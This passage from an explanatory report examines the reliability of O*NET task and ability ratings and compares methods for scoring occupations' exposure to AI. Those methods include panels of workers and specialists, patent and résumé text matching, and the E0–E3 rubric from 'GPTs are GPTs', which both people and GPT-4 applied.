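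The share of workers who say they need an ability can rise while its mean importance rating falls. Suppose four workers in ten say they need one and each rates its importance at 4. If four others then say they need it too but rate it 2, the share doubles to 80% while the mean falls from 4 to 3. In O*NET's task ratings, the same change would move a task from supplemental (40% relevance) to core (80% relevance and a mean importance of exactly 3.0).

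Task statements are less open to this kind of inflation because they are easier to check. Colleagues could contradict a clerk who claims to prepare the payroll, but they have no similar way to check a claim that the job requires inductive reasoning. O*NET's respondents probably also have less to gain from inflating their ratings than workers whose own employer is analysing their job, since O*NET publishes only averages for the whole occupation.

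Carelessness is harder to study, because a careless answer may look like an accurate description of an unusual job. The National Research Council could find no public documentation of how O*NET flags respondents with unusual answers. Weekley and colleagues tried a simpler method, deleting every rating more than 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, and the remaining ratings were no more accurate. This hints that unusual answers aren't necessarily bad, but the raters in that study were judging personality traits, and deleting single ratings is a milder step than discarding a whole questionnaire.

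### Questions that respondents struggled with

Some of the disagreement among raters comes from the questions. In 1998, after few employers and workers had answered the prototype questionnaires, the Department of Labor asked a working group to make them shorter and easier to answer. The group had experts review the questions, held focus groups and interviewed respondents.

According to the National Research Council's summary of the findings, respondents had trouble with the instructions and found some of the judgements difficult. The questionnaires were written at too high a reading level, did not properly define terms such as "level" and "importance," and did not specify whether to describe the job's past, present or future. Respondents also found many of the behavioural anchors (short examples of work that mark points on a scale) unfamiliar or distracting.

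The group simplified the layout and some of the wording, asked about importance before level, and let respondents mark an item as not relevant. It dropped a few items because no respondent could understand them. It also removed some anchors from some scales and rounded the positions of the rest to whole numbers, so an example that experts had placed at 3.13 moved to 3. But it still used anchors, and it kept separate scales for importance and level in four of the questionnaires. It tested the revised version on a small group of RTI employees, mainly to see how long it took. The panel judged these revisions "inadequate to ensure that the surveys are understandable and usable," and recommended a proper study of how raters interpret the scales.

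The generalized work activity "Identifying Objects, Actions, and Events" is an example of an item that is hard to rate. The questionnaire asked workers what level of this activity their job needed, and gave examples for three levels: testing an automobile transmission for level 2, judging whether food products are acceptable for level 4, and determining how a virus reacts to a new drug for level 6. A receptionist would have to decide whether recognising callers is more like testing a transmission or judging food. The item's definition also combined several activities, including categorising, estimating, and detecting changes in circumstances, so a worker who does only one of these still has to give a single answer for all of them.

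The anchors also mixed difficulty with specialised knowledge. The high anchor for reading comprehension was a journal article on surgery. The panel noted that a winner of the Nobel Prize in literature might find it incomprehensible, while a person with some surgical knowledge might find it quite easy. A 2003 study for the Social Security Administration found a consistent bias of this kind, with examples from medicine, law and science placed near the top of the scales regardless of their difficulty.

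Handel pointed out that the examples at level 6 of the seven-point scale were extreme, including arguing a case before the Supreme Court and negotiating a treaty as an ambassador. The first complete version of the database had 809 occupations and 161 items with a level scale, which gave 130,249 average level ratings. Only 81 were 6.5 or higher, and about 1.75% were 5.5 or higher. Because the top of the scale was almost empty, the ratings of the most demanding occupations were close together.

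Even with milder anchors, average ratings would probably not have spanned the full scale. An average of 6.5 requires at least half the raters to choose 7, and averages over many people seldom reach the end of any scale. Still, a worker who sees the Supreme Court used as the example for level 6 has good reason to rate no higher than 5.

Handel's other main finding was that the importance and level scales gave almost the same information. Across occupations, they correlated at 0.92 on average (0.95 in the pretest), which means they shared about 85% of their variance. Some of that overlap is automatic, because O*NET sets the level to zero when a respondent calls an item unimportant. Even so, the National Research Council concluded that a single scale would save respondents time and lose little information.

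The Center has since revised the level scale anchors, first for skills and abilities and later, as its *O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates* describes, for knowledge and generalized work activities. Handel's counts come from ratings made with the old anchors, so more ratings may now fall at the top of the scale. New anchors can't change the fact that many items are about abstract concepts.

### Do the flawed questions still give useful answers?

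Handel thought the ratings were better than the questions. He matched O*NET's scores to the wages of 223,011 workers in the Current Population Survey, a monthly federal survey of households. The average correlation with wages was 0.37 for scores on work with data and management, and 0.27 for scores on dealing with people. Correlations for physical work clustered around zero. This is roughly what economists would expect from accurate ratings. The average over all 239 items was only 0.19, but many of them, such as exposure to noise, have no obvious connection to pay. People in the same occupation also earn different wages, so no score for a whole occupation could predict an individual's wage closely.

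His explanation was that people try to answer even confusing questions sensibly, and that averaging their answers removes much of the individual variation. If one nurse takes "level" to mean difficulty and another takes it to mean responsibility, both will probably still rate nursing above filing.

Correlations with wages support the ratings of an occupation's overall position better than they support any particular item. The need for good near vision correlated with wages at 0.38, and programming skill at only 0.27. Few employers pay extra for eyesight, so near vision probably reflects desk work. Handel also found that about a dozen items on thinking and reasoning were almost interchangeable, with an internal consistency of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. Respondents may have had one general impression of how much thinking the job involved and based every answer on it. Each item would then correlate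 with wages whether or not anyone understood its definition. A researcher could safely use the average of the dozen to compare occupations, but should not read much into the difference between the ratings for inductive and deductive reasoning.

### What carries over to the task ratings

Most of this criticism concerns questions that O*NET doesn't ask about tasks. The task questionnaire has no level scale or anchors. Each statement describes something people in the occupation do, in terms they are likely to know.

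Dierdorff and Morgeson, whose work the National Research Council cites, analysed importance ratings of tasks, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and traits from 47,137 workers in more than 300 occupations. Ratings of vague, hard-to-observe items, such as traits, were less reliable, and more of their variation came from the raters' own quirks. *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a study of accuracy in job analysis, found that questionnaires which break a job into specific behaviours matched an outside analysis better than questionnaires about the job as a whole.

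Some of the problems carry over. The importance scale labels its points with phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important" but doesn't define them, so respondents must decide for themselves whether a task is important because it takes up the day, because mistakes have serious consequences, or because the boss cares about it. The panel noted that raters seem to do this fairly consistently, but considered the results useful only for relative comparisons. A task rated 4 isn't twice as important as one rated 2, and it doesn't take twice as long.

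Task statements can also combine several things, as work activities do. The top task for bookkeeping clerks is to use accounting software "to record, store, and analyze information." A clerk who enters invoices all day and leaves the analysis to an accountant has to give one rating for the whole sentence. This hardly matters for most uses of O*NET, since the clerk does use the software, but it matters more when a researcher wants to know which part of the task a computer could take over.

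Relevance and frequency are the most factual of the three task ratings, because an employer's records could show whether a clerk prepares the payroll and how many times a month. Importance is the rating that researchers most often use as a weight, but no record could confirm that the importance of payroll is 4.72 rather than 4.2.

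## Why is exposure to AI hard for workers and expert panels to rate?

A bookkeeping clerk can say from memory whether payroll is part of the job and how often it is done. To rate payroll's exposure to AI, a rater has to know what preparing a payroll involves, including problems such as late timesheets and changed bank details, and how much of that work current AI systems can do. Exposure is a novel construct, meaning that O*NET's designers did not build the survey to measure it and raters have little experience judging it.

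### Knowing the job and knowing the AI

The National Center for O*NET Development has looked into adding AI ratings to the database. For that purpose, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. They doubt that people can supply valid ratings, because one person seldom has all the knowledge needed to rate exposure. Workers and supervisors know the job but may not know what AI can do, while AI specialists may not know what doing the job well requires.

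Putka and colleagues point out that averaging the ratings of more people reduces the errors peculiar to each rater, but does not remove a gap in knowledge that the whole group shares. If 50 clerks have only used a free chatbot that cannot open a spreadsheet, all 50 will tend to underrate what AI can do with a payroll, and their average rating will tend to be too low.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If k people rate a task and all lean the same way by the same amount, then

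expected squared error = bias² + variance / k

Bias is the error the raters share, and variance measures how widely their individual answers scatter around their average. Increasing k reduces only the error from variance, so the bias term is not divided by k. The table below uses a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Its last column gives the chance that the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true score.

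| Raters | Expected squared error | Typical size of the error | Chance that the interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 | 1.12 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.55 | 39% |
| 50 | 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 | 0.52 | 6% |

Without the bias, going from 5 raters to 50 would cut the squared error tenfold, from 0.20 to 0.02. With the bias, the squared error falls by only 40%, and no number of raters can bring it below 0.25. Adding raters also narrows the confidence interval around the wrong score, so a panel of 50 looks far more precise than a panel of 5, but its interval almost always misses the true score.

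Those figures are invented, and Putka and colleagues do not estimate how large the shared error is in practice. How much harm it does also depends on how researchers use the ratings. If clerks overrate every task by 0.5, the tasks stay in the same order, and only comparisons with a fixed cut-off are affected. A bias that varies between occupations is worse. If programmers judge AI accurately and warehouse workers underrate it, part of the measured gap in exposure between their jobs will come from differences in how familiar they are with AI.

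The argument is weaker for some occupations. A programmer who hands work to an AI agent every day knows both the job and how AI performs in it. Such people are still a minority. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 21% of US workers said they used AI for at least some of their work.

### No agreed definition and no answer key

Raters also have to know what "exposure" means, but researchers define it differently. In the studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, "AI" may refer to machine-learning programs, a list of ten applications, systems built on a GPT model, or agents that carry out several steps by themselves. The effect to be judged may be automation, augmentation or either. In *GPTs are GPTs*, for example, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) treat exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, and their raters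 counted a task as exposed if a GPT model would at least halve the time it takes.

Suppose preparing a payroll takes a clerk four hours, or an hour and a half with AI, most of it spent checking. Under the halving rule the task is exposed, because AI cuts the time by more than half. A rater asked whether AI can automate the task would say no, since the clerk still does part of it and remains responsible for the result. Two raters who agree on the facts could therefore give the task opposite scores because they are answering different questions.

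Whole studies also differ in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) used three earlier measures and noted that each makes different assumptions about what AI can do. One was based on crowd ratings of human abilities, and another on matching the wording of AI patents to task statements. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports that these two measures have a correlation of only 0.31 across occupations, so they share about a tenth of their variance.

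Steele and Cruz found that six exposure models made markedly different predictions, so they averaged five of them, including their own. Averaging models, like averaging raters, reduces the errors specific to one model but keeps any assumption that all of them share. An average is also hard to interpret if some scores measure whether AI can do a task and others measure whether it can help with the task.

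Training could teach raters a common definition, and O*NET's trained analysts do agree closely. But raters can agree and still be wrong, so a trainer needs practice tasks with known answers to check whether they apply a definition of exposure correctly. For the halving rule, timing workers with and without AI could supply those answers, though doing so for 18,838 tasks would be an enormous job.

Even a correct rating would soon go out of date because AI models are improving. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI models' work on thousands of text-based O*NET tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models from mid-2024 produced usable work about 60% of the time, and the best from the third quarter of 2025 did so more than 70% of the time. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the failure rate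 halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

The median occupation's task ratings in O*NET are more than three years old, and at the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, the AI failure rate would more than halve in that time. A three-year-old rating of whether AI can prepare payroll would be out of date, though a clerk's rating of how much payroll matters would probably still hold. Putka and colleagues recommend repeating AI ratings regularly, even for occupations whose tasks have not changed.

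### How earlier studies divided the judgement

Researchers were asking people to rate work for AI or automation well before ChatGPT. Frey and Osborne published an influential study of whole occupations in 2013, and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock published a rubric for machine learning in 2018. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, used ratings of human abilities, and Pew Research Center (2023) rated O*NET's generalized work activities. All four are outdated as descriptions of AI, but they show different ways of working with raters who know only part of what they need to know.

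| Study | Who rated | What they rated | What they had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Technology experts | 70 occupations | Whether computers could do the whole job |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Crowd workers | 2,069 detailed work activities | Scores from 1 to 5 on 23 criteria for machine learning |
| Felten and colleagues | Crowd workers | Pairs made from 10 AI applications and 52 O*NET abilities | Whether the two were related |
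| Pew Research Center | Its own staff | 41 generalized work activities | Low, medium or high exposure |

Frey and Osborne relied on experts in the technology, who depended on O*NET's descriptions for knowledge of the jobs. The experts labelled 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt sure about, and a statistical model then extended the pattern to all 702. Because they settled the labels together, there are no separate ratings from which to calculate agreement. Any misconception they shared about the 70 occupations would have affected the model's estimates for the other 632.

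Schaal describes a survey in which Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people attending AI conferences in 2018 for forecasts about work in general. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of human tasks within ten years. Schaal objects that a consensus among computer scientists is limited evidence about the labour market. Because the forecasts were not about particular occupations, they also can't be used to compare a clerk's tasks with a nurse's.

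Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock built knowledge of AI into their rubric, so raters did not have to know what a machine-learning system could do. The raters scored each activity on 23 criteria that together indicate whether a program could learn to turn the activity's inputs into its outputs. This works around the raters' ignorance, but it moves their shared error into the rubric. The criteria suit a program that learns one task from many examples, the usual kind of machine learning in 2018. They fit a language model less well, because it can follow written instructions for a task it was not specifically trained on. Even perfect agreement among raters on all 23 criteria would not remove this limitation.

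Felten and colleagues asked crowd workers only whether an AI application, such as language modelling or image recognition, was related to an ability on O*NET's list. The researchers added up these links to give each ability an exposure score, then averaged the scores for each occupation, weighting each ability by how much the occupation needs it according to O*NET. O*NET's analysts supplied the knowledge of the jobs, and nobody had to judge an occupation's exposure directly.

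The raters' answers contain little information about how well AI performs. A person may reasonably say that language modelling is related to reading comprehension without knowing how well a model reads a contract. Felten and colleagues also took no position on whether AI would replace workers or help them, so a high score is compatible with either.

Pew Research Center had the fewest items to rate. According to Putka and colleagues, its staff considered how likely it was that AI at the time could replace or complement each of the 41 activities. They rated 16 activities high, 16 medium and 9 low, and resolved ambiguous cases by looking at the more detailed activities under them. As with Frey and Osborne, the staff reached their ratings by consensus, so there is no disagreement to measure. Every occupation shares the 41 activities, so "Getting Information" has the same exposure rating for a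 surgeon and a shuttle driver. All the differences in exposure between occupations come from O*NET's importance ratings.

### When workers and AI specialists rated the same tasks

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, is the most direct test of the split in knowledge. Between January and May 2025, the team collected ratings from 1,500 workers and 52 AI specialists on 844 O*NET tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month, drawn from 104 occupations. The team recruited workers through LinkedIn and the online platforms Prolific and Upwork, and each worker rated only tasks they had done. The specialists were doctoral researchers and practitioners with experience building AI agents.

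For automation, workers rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them, while specialists rated how far current AI could do it. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.17. People may want to keep a task that AI does well or be glad to lose one that it does badly, so the low correlation is not evidence that either group misjudges AI.

The other rating used a five-level scale of human involvement, from AI handling the task alone to AI needing a person's continuous involvement. Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level they desired, but the workers were asked how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively." That is close to what the specialists judged, which was the level that current AI made feasible.

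Workers' and specialists' most common answers about how much human involvement was necessary matched on 26.9% of tasks. They would have matched on 20% if either group had picked levels at random. Workers thought more human involvement was necessary than specialists did on 47.5% of tasks, and specialists thought more was necessary on the remaining 25.6%.

The split-expertise argument predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Workers may see difficulties that specialists miss, or they may not know how far AI has come. Their preferences may also have influenced their answers. One reason they could tick for wanting collaboration was that the task involved high-stakes decisions they would like to control. The ratings show that the groups differ and in which direction, but not which group is closer to the truth.

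The specialists also disagreed with one another. Shao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on ratings with an alpha above 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. At least two specialists rated each task, and the team added reviews to keep the ratings of any one task from spreading too far apart. It is impossible to tell from alpha whether the remaining disagreement came from ignorance of the jobs, different views of AI or an unclear scale.

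Workers' ratings of how much they wanted automation varied far more from person to person than from task to task. Shao and colleagues estimated that differences between tasks accounted for about 5% of the variance that remained after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. They collected 7,016 ratings, or at most about eight per task. The average of eight such ratings has a reliability of about 0.30 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The average of two specialists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.70 if a single specialist's reliability is roughly the alpha of 0.54.

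These figures are not a fair comparison, because the workers were reporting a preference. Two clerks can disagree about whether they want AI to do the payroll and both be right. But the figures do show that such a panel's average depends strongly on who is in it. Workers who strongly agreed that AI relieves people of tedious work gave ratings 0.69 points higher than the baseline group, other things being equal, while the typical difference between tasks was only about 0.26 points.

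In a robustness check on a subset of 238 tasks, the team found a much stronger task signal, about 40% of the variance. But it had chosen tasks on which workers agreed more than usual and whose average ratings were far from the overall mean, and that selection was bound to raise the share.

Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that many workers may not know how AI is developing, and that some may hold back honest answers because they fear for their jobs or think their employer is watching. Workers who worried more about losing their jobs wanted automation somewhat less, with a correlation of −0.22. If that worry also biased their judgement of what AI can do, the error would be shared across workers, and a larger sample would not remove it.

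### Mixed panels, briefings and real output

Researchers can try to close the gap in knowledge, for example by combining workers and AI specialists in one panel. In the formula, the panel's bias then becomes the average of the two groups' biases. If clerks underrate a task by 0.5 and specialists overrate it by 0.5, the biases cancel, and a panel with 25 of each has an expected squared error of 0.02.

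However, if both groups overrate the task, the clerks by 0.5 and the specialists by 0.3, the mixed panel has a bias of 0.4 and does worse than specialists alone. Researchers need a correct answer to compare with to tell which case applies. Putka and colleagues similarly conclude that a mix of expertise can help, but that each rating may still come from someone with a very partial understanding.

Discussion could do more than averaging, since a clerk can tell a specialist about problems such as late timesheets. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, tried part of this in *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland about 2,861 tasks from the Polish classification of occupations, and each person rated the automation potential of 35 tasks from 0 to 100. A smaller group of national and international experts then rated tasks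 and discussed them over several rounds. Where the survey and expert scores were far apart, the experts settled on the score that seemed most reasonable, which raised some scores and lowered others. The result is a single agreed score, but its accuracy depends on the experts, because the workers only gave ratings and did not join the discussion.

As a short form of training, the Polish survey also had respondents read a briefing before rating tasks. The briefing distinguished generative AI from other AI and listed things generative AI could do, such as translating, writing computer code and producing or describing images. Everyone saw the briefing, so the survey cannot show how much it helped.

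Many respondents still answered "don't know." Gmyrek and colleagues dropped 105 people who gave that answer for most of their tasks, and removed 1,167 "don't know" answers from the rest. In technical and manual occupations about 10% of answers were "don't know," compared with 5% elsewhere. Differences in how much people knew about AI or used it did not seem to explain the gap, so Gmyrek and colleagues suspect that respondents felt unsure about the specialised work itself.

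Some respondents may have answered "don't know" because they were unfamiliar with the task. They rated tasks from their broad occupational group, such as craft workers or machine operators, and many of those tasks belonged to someone else's job. One of the three tasks with the most "don't know" answers was running the centrifuges and filters that separate yeast slurry from fermented liquid. Another was cleaning and organising the workstation, which is easy to understand, so some respondents may have been unsure how a text and image generator related to it. Surveying workers therefore guarantees that raters know the job only if each person rates tasks from their own occupation.

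Showing raters what AI actually produces removes much of the guesswork. Mertens and colleagues wrote up to two concrete examples of each task, with all the information needed to do it. Five language models from a set of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the work first judged whether the example was realistic, and the researchers discarded those that were not. The same people then scored each response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would regard it, where 7 or more meant that the manager could use it without edits. The study has more than 60,000 such judgements, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

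A clerk who has never used a chatbot can judge a model's response well, because the question is whether a particular piece of work is good enough. That takes knowledge of the job but not of AI. The method also needs no abstract definition of exposure, although the researchers still had to choose the cut-off for a passing score. Of the responses, 60% scored at least 7, just under 50% scored at least 8 (the quality of an average worker), and 27% scored at least 9 (better than an average worker). Because the models were released at different times, their ratings on the same scale also show how AI changed.

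The method excludes work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, because each example had to be self-contained and the models were told to keep to 700 words. A clerk could grade a memo explaining a payroll error, but the study could not test whether AI can run the payroll in the company's accounting system. The researchers also used GPT-4 to choose tasks that a language model might shorten by at least 10%, so the sample of about a third of O*NET's tasks depends on an AI model's judgement. The results do not measure exposure itself, because a task that AI cannot complete may still change a great deal with its help.

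Human ratings are also expensive to collect, which Putka and colleagues give as a second reason to doubt them. Having 20 people rate the tasks in each of the 911 occupations that have task ratings would take 18,220 raters. O*NET expected to collect about that many completed questionnaires from its sampled workers in three years, and the ratings would have to be collected again as AI improved.

Putka and colleagues propose using language models as raters instead. A model may have information about both the job and AI from its training, and researchers can add more of either to the prompt. The formula applies to models too, so averaging several models, or several runs of one, reduces the scatter in their scores but not their shared mistakes. For example, all the models might have learned about AI from text written before the newest systems existed.

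## How do researchers score task statements automatically, and why?

The most obvious reason to have a computer score tasks is that human rating takes a lot of time. If five people each spent one minute on each of the 18,838 task statements in O*NET release 31.0, they would produce 94,190 ratings in about 1,570 hours of work, or 39 forty-hour weeks. Those ratings would cover only one question, such as whether AI could halve the time a task takes. A question about automation would take another 1,570 hours, and so would every update.

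Researchers can also write a short program that has a language model score the tasks. *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures* used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score 18,796 tasks on five scales in three separate runs, producing about 282,000 scores. At a minute per score, people would have needed about 4,700 hours.

Researchers can also repeat automated scoring under controlled conditions. They can change one sentence of the rubric, score every task again and see which scores change. This is hard to do with a panel, because people remember the tasks they have rated and a later panel consists of different people. Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Towards the Terminator Economy* that, because they used open models, which anyone can download, other researchers can run newer models through the same procedure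 and measure how far exposure has risen.

Scores from older and newer language models are hard to compare because each model is both the rater and an example of the technology it rates. If a newer model gives payroll a higher score, AI may have become better at payroll, or the newer model may tend to give higher scores. It might also give some tasks lower scores because it has more information about what clerks do. To separate the two effects, a researcher could have both models score the tasks using the same written description of what AI can do before updating that description.

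Researchers may not repeat automated scoring even when it is cheap. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that employment studies in 2026 still use scores GPT-4 produced in 2023, partly because nobody designed that measurement to be rerun.

### Matching tasks to descriptions of AI

Before language models could judge tasks, researchers compared the wording of task statements with that of documents about AI. Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford University, used patents, reasoning that they show what inventors are trying to make machines do. He extracted about 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*.

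Webb's program extracted verb-noun pairs such as "diagnose disease" and "recognize image" from the titles of AI patents and from O*NET's task statements. A task scored higher the more often pairs like its own appeared in the patents. Webb then averaged the task scores for each occupation, weighting them by O*NET's importance, relevance and frequency ratings.

The method needs no raters, and nobody has to define exposure for a panel. But a pair of words captures little of a task's meaning. In "Prepare and process payroll information," the object of both verbs is "information," so a simple program would look for patents about preparing or processing information and find many that have nothing to do with payroll. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), which ranks occupations with its own patent measure, also lists the reliance on word pairs as a limitation.

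Patents also miss some uses of AI. A firm that applies a standard algorithm to its private data usually has nothing to patent. Patent titles also describe the uses of single-purpose programs better than those of language models. A patent on a way to train a language model need not mention letters, contracts or invoices, although the model may help with all three.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used résumés instead of patents and compared whole sentences instead of word pairs. They searched job descriptions from LinkedIn profiles, compiled by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, for keywords that identified people who build or install AI systems for their employers. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, then extracted what each person's AI was for and discarded vague mentions. This yielded more than a million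 distinct uses of AI from about 500,000 positions. One JPMorgan employee's description, for example, yielded two uses: forecasting risk and fraud in lending, and assessing credit risk and regulatory compliance.

Next, the researchers converted each use and each of roughly 20,000 O*NET tasks into an embedding, a list of more than a thousand numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings, even if they share few words. They counted a use as relevant to a task if the similarity between them was in the top 5% of all use-task pairs.

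A task's exposure in a given firm and year is then

exposure = (relevant uses / N) × log(1 + N)

where N is the number of AI uses in the firm. Suppose a bank has 200 uses of AI, 30 of them relevant to reconciling accounts. The share is 0.15, log(201) is 5.30, and the exposure is 0.80. A smaller bank with three relevant uses out of 20 has the same share, but log(21) is 3.04, so its exposure is only 0.46. The logarithm gives firms credit for using more AI, with diminishing returns.

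This measure can differ between two people in the same occupation because their employers use AI for different things. At JPMorgan, the most exposed tasks belonged to accountants, auditors and other financial specialists. At Walmart, the tasks of purchasing managers and buyers were among the most exposed because of the company's pricing and supply-chain systems.

The cut-off counts one pair in twenty as relevant however good or bad the AI is, so the scores can rank tasks and firms but cannot show what share of work AI can do. Similar wording also doesn't show whether a system worked, or whether it replaced the worker or helped. To find out, Hampole and colleagues compared tasks within the same firm, occupation and year. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the firm's later job advertisements asked for the related skills about 2% less, relative to its other tasks. They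 took this as a sign that the AI was substituting for people.

Their data run to 2023, so they mostly describe the machine learning that came before generative AI. They also miss firms that buy their AI and employ nobody to build it. Text matching can only find uses that somebody has already written about, so it is better suited to measuring where firms apply AI than to judging what AI could do with a task nobody has tried it on.

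### The rubric in *GPTs are GPTs*

Most later scoring studies borrow from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania that first appeared in 2023 and was published in *Science* in 2024. They wrote a rubric that both people and GPT-4 could apply to a task statement.

Under the rubric, the rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has OpenAI's most powerful language model, a laptop, and any software or hardware that the task mentions. The model reads and writes text, takes in up to 2,000 words of context and has no information from the past year unless the user supplies it. The rater then gives the task one of four labels.

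| Label | When it applies | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time the task takes at equal quality | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing defective products |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone, through a chat window, can at least halve the time | Applying theory to create new computing technology |
| E2, exposure with added software | The model alone may not halve the time, but software built on it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
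| E3, exposure with images | The model could do it together with a system that views and creates images | Reading text from PDFs |

The researchers merged E3 into E2 for their analysis, which left three categories. "Equal quality" means the person who receives the work would not notice or care that the worker had used AI.

A rater would probably label payroll E2. A chat window limited to 2,000 words cannot hold a company's timesheets or reach its accounting system, but payroll software with a language model inside is easy to imagine. The rubric itself uses the word "imagine", so an E2 label is partly a judgement about products that did not yet exist. Raters with more experience of software may find more such products plausible.

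The researchers admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They wanted a number that raters could interpret easily, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In their own trial labelling, the AI could usually do the core of the work, or nearly all of it, for tasks that met the threshold.

Taken literally, the definition of E0 covers every task that the model alone cannot speed up enough, including the tasks meant for E2, so a rater has to read all the definitions together to tell the two apart. The examples also use E2 for reasons other than missing software. One labels an allergist's prescribing of medication E2 because a person must still make the final decision, a matter of responsibility that no added software would change.

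### Who applied the labels

The researchers labelled the detailed work activities that clearly needed physical work or dexterity, and contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier GPT models for OpenAI labelled the rest. Labelling activities instead of tasks saved much labour. The researchers then applied the activity labels to the linked tasks, and had the contractors label tasks directly where there was no linked activity or the activity labels gave no clear answer.

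The shortcut lost information because the contractors mostly did not know which occupations an activity came from. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers who cash a customer's cheque in person and online merchants who email a confirmation, so one label cannot be right for both. The contractors knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and the researchers warn that this may have biased their judgements of unfamiliar work.

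An early version of GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks in O*NET release 27.2, reading each one together with its occupation. Its rubric differed slightly from the one the human annotators used, because the researchers had adjusted the wording until the model's labels matched a sample of their own more closely.

### From labels to α, β and ζ

*GPTs are GPTs* combines the labels into three totals. Alpha (α) counts only E1, so it measures what a chatbot could speed up by itself. Beta (β) also counts E2 at half weight, to allow for the investment that the added software would need. Zeta (ζ) counts E2 in full and serves as an upper limit.

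The researchers score an occupation by averaging over its tasks, usually counting O*NET's core tasks twice. For an occupation with three core tasks and two supplemental ones, the weights add up to 8. Each cell in the last three columns is the task's weight times the credit for its label.

| Task | Weight | Label | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First core task | 2 | E1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second core task | 2 | E2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
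| Third core task | 2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First supplemental task | 1 | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second supplemental task | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum divided by 8 | | | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

With equal weights the three totals would be 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, so the double weight matters little here. Other studies weight tasks by importance or estimated time instead.

The choice between α, β and ζ matters far more. Using the human labels, the researchers found that at least half the tasks were exposed in 2.3% of occupations under α, 21.6% under β and 47.3% under ζ. The *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports a similar gap for jobs. About 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, but the share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

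No measurement can establish that E2 should have a weight of one half. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice because it reflects how much unrealised potential a researcher wants to count as exposure today. A planner deciding which workers to retrain this year might set it near zero, while one designing a university course might set it near one.

None of the totals predicts job losses. A task that AI does in half the time counts the same whether the employer then cuts staff or the clerk takes on other work. The researchers also left out cost, regulation and whether firms would adopt the tools.

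### How closely GPT-4 matched the people

Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones by the share of tasks on which they matched and by the correlation between them. They also ran a second, slightly different prompt to check whether GPT-4's labels were consistent across the two. The fourth column of the table below shows how often the two sets of labels being compared would have matched if each had been assigned at random in its actual proportions.

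| Total | Human and GPT-4 labels match | Correlation | Match expected by chance | GPT-4's labels from two prompts match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 80.8% | 0.22 | 75% | 91.1% |
| β | 65.6% | 0.59 | 39% | 76.0% |
| ζ | 82.1% | 0.65 | 50% | 82.4% |

People and GPT-4 agreed on α for 80.8% of tasks, but chance alone would give about 75%. Both rarely used E1, so they agreed mostly on tasks that neither gave that label. People gave E1 to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to 14%, and they disagreed on 19.2%, so both chose E1 for only about 5% of tasks ((15 + 14 − 19.2) / 2 = 4.9). GPT-4 therefore matched roughly a third of the human E1 labels, and the two almost identical exposure averages came from largely different tasks.

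Agreement on ζ, which measures only whether a task has any exposure, is much more convincing. The human and GPT-4 answers matched on 82% of tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling exposed work from unexposed work seems easier than deciding whether a chatbot is enough or the task needs added software.

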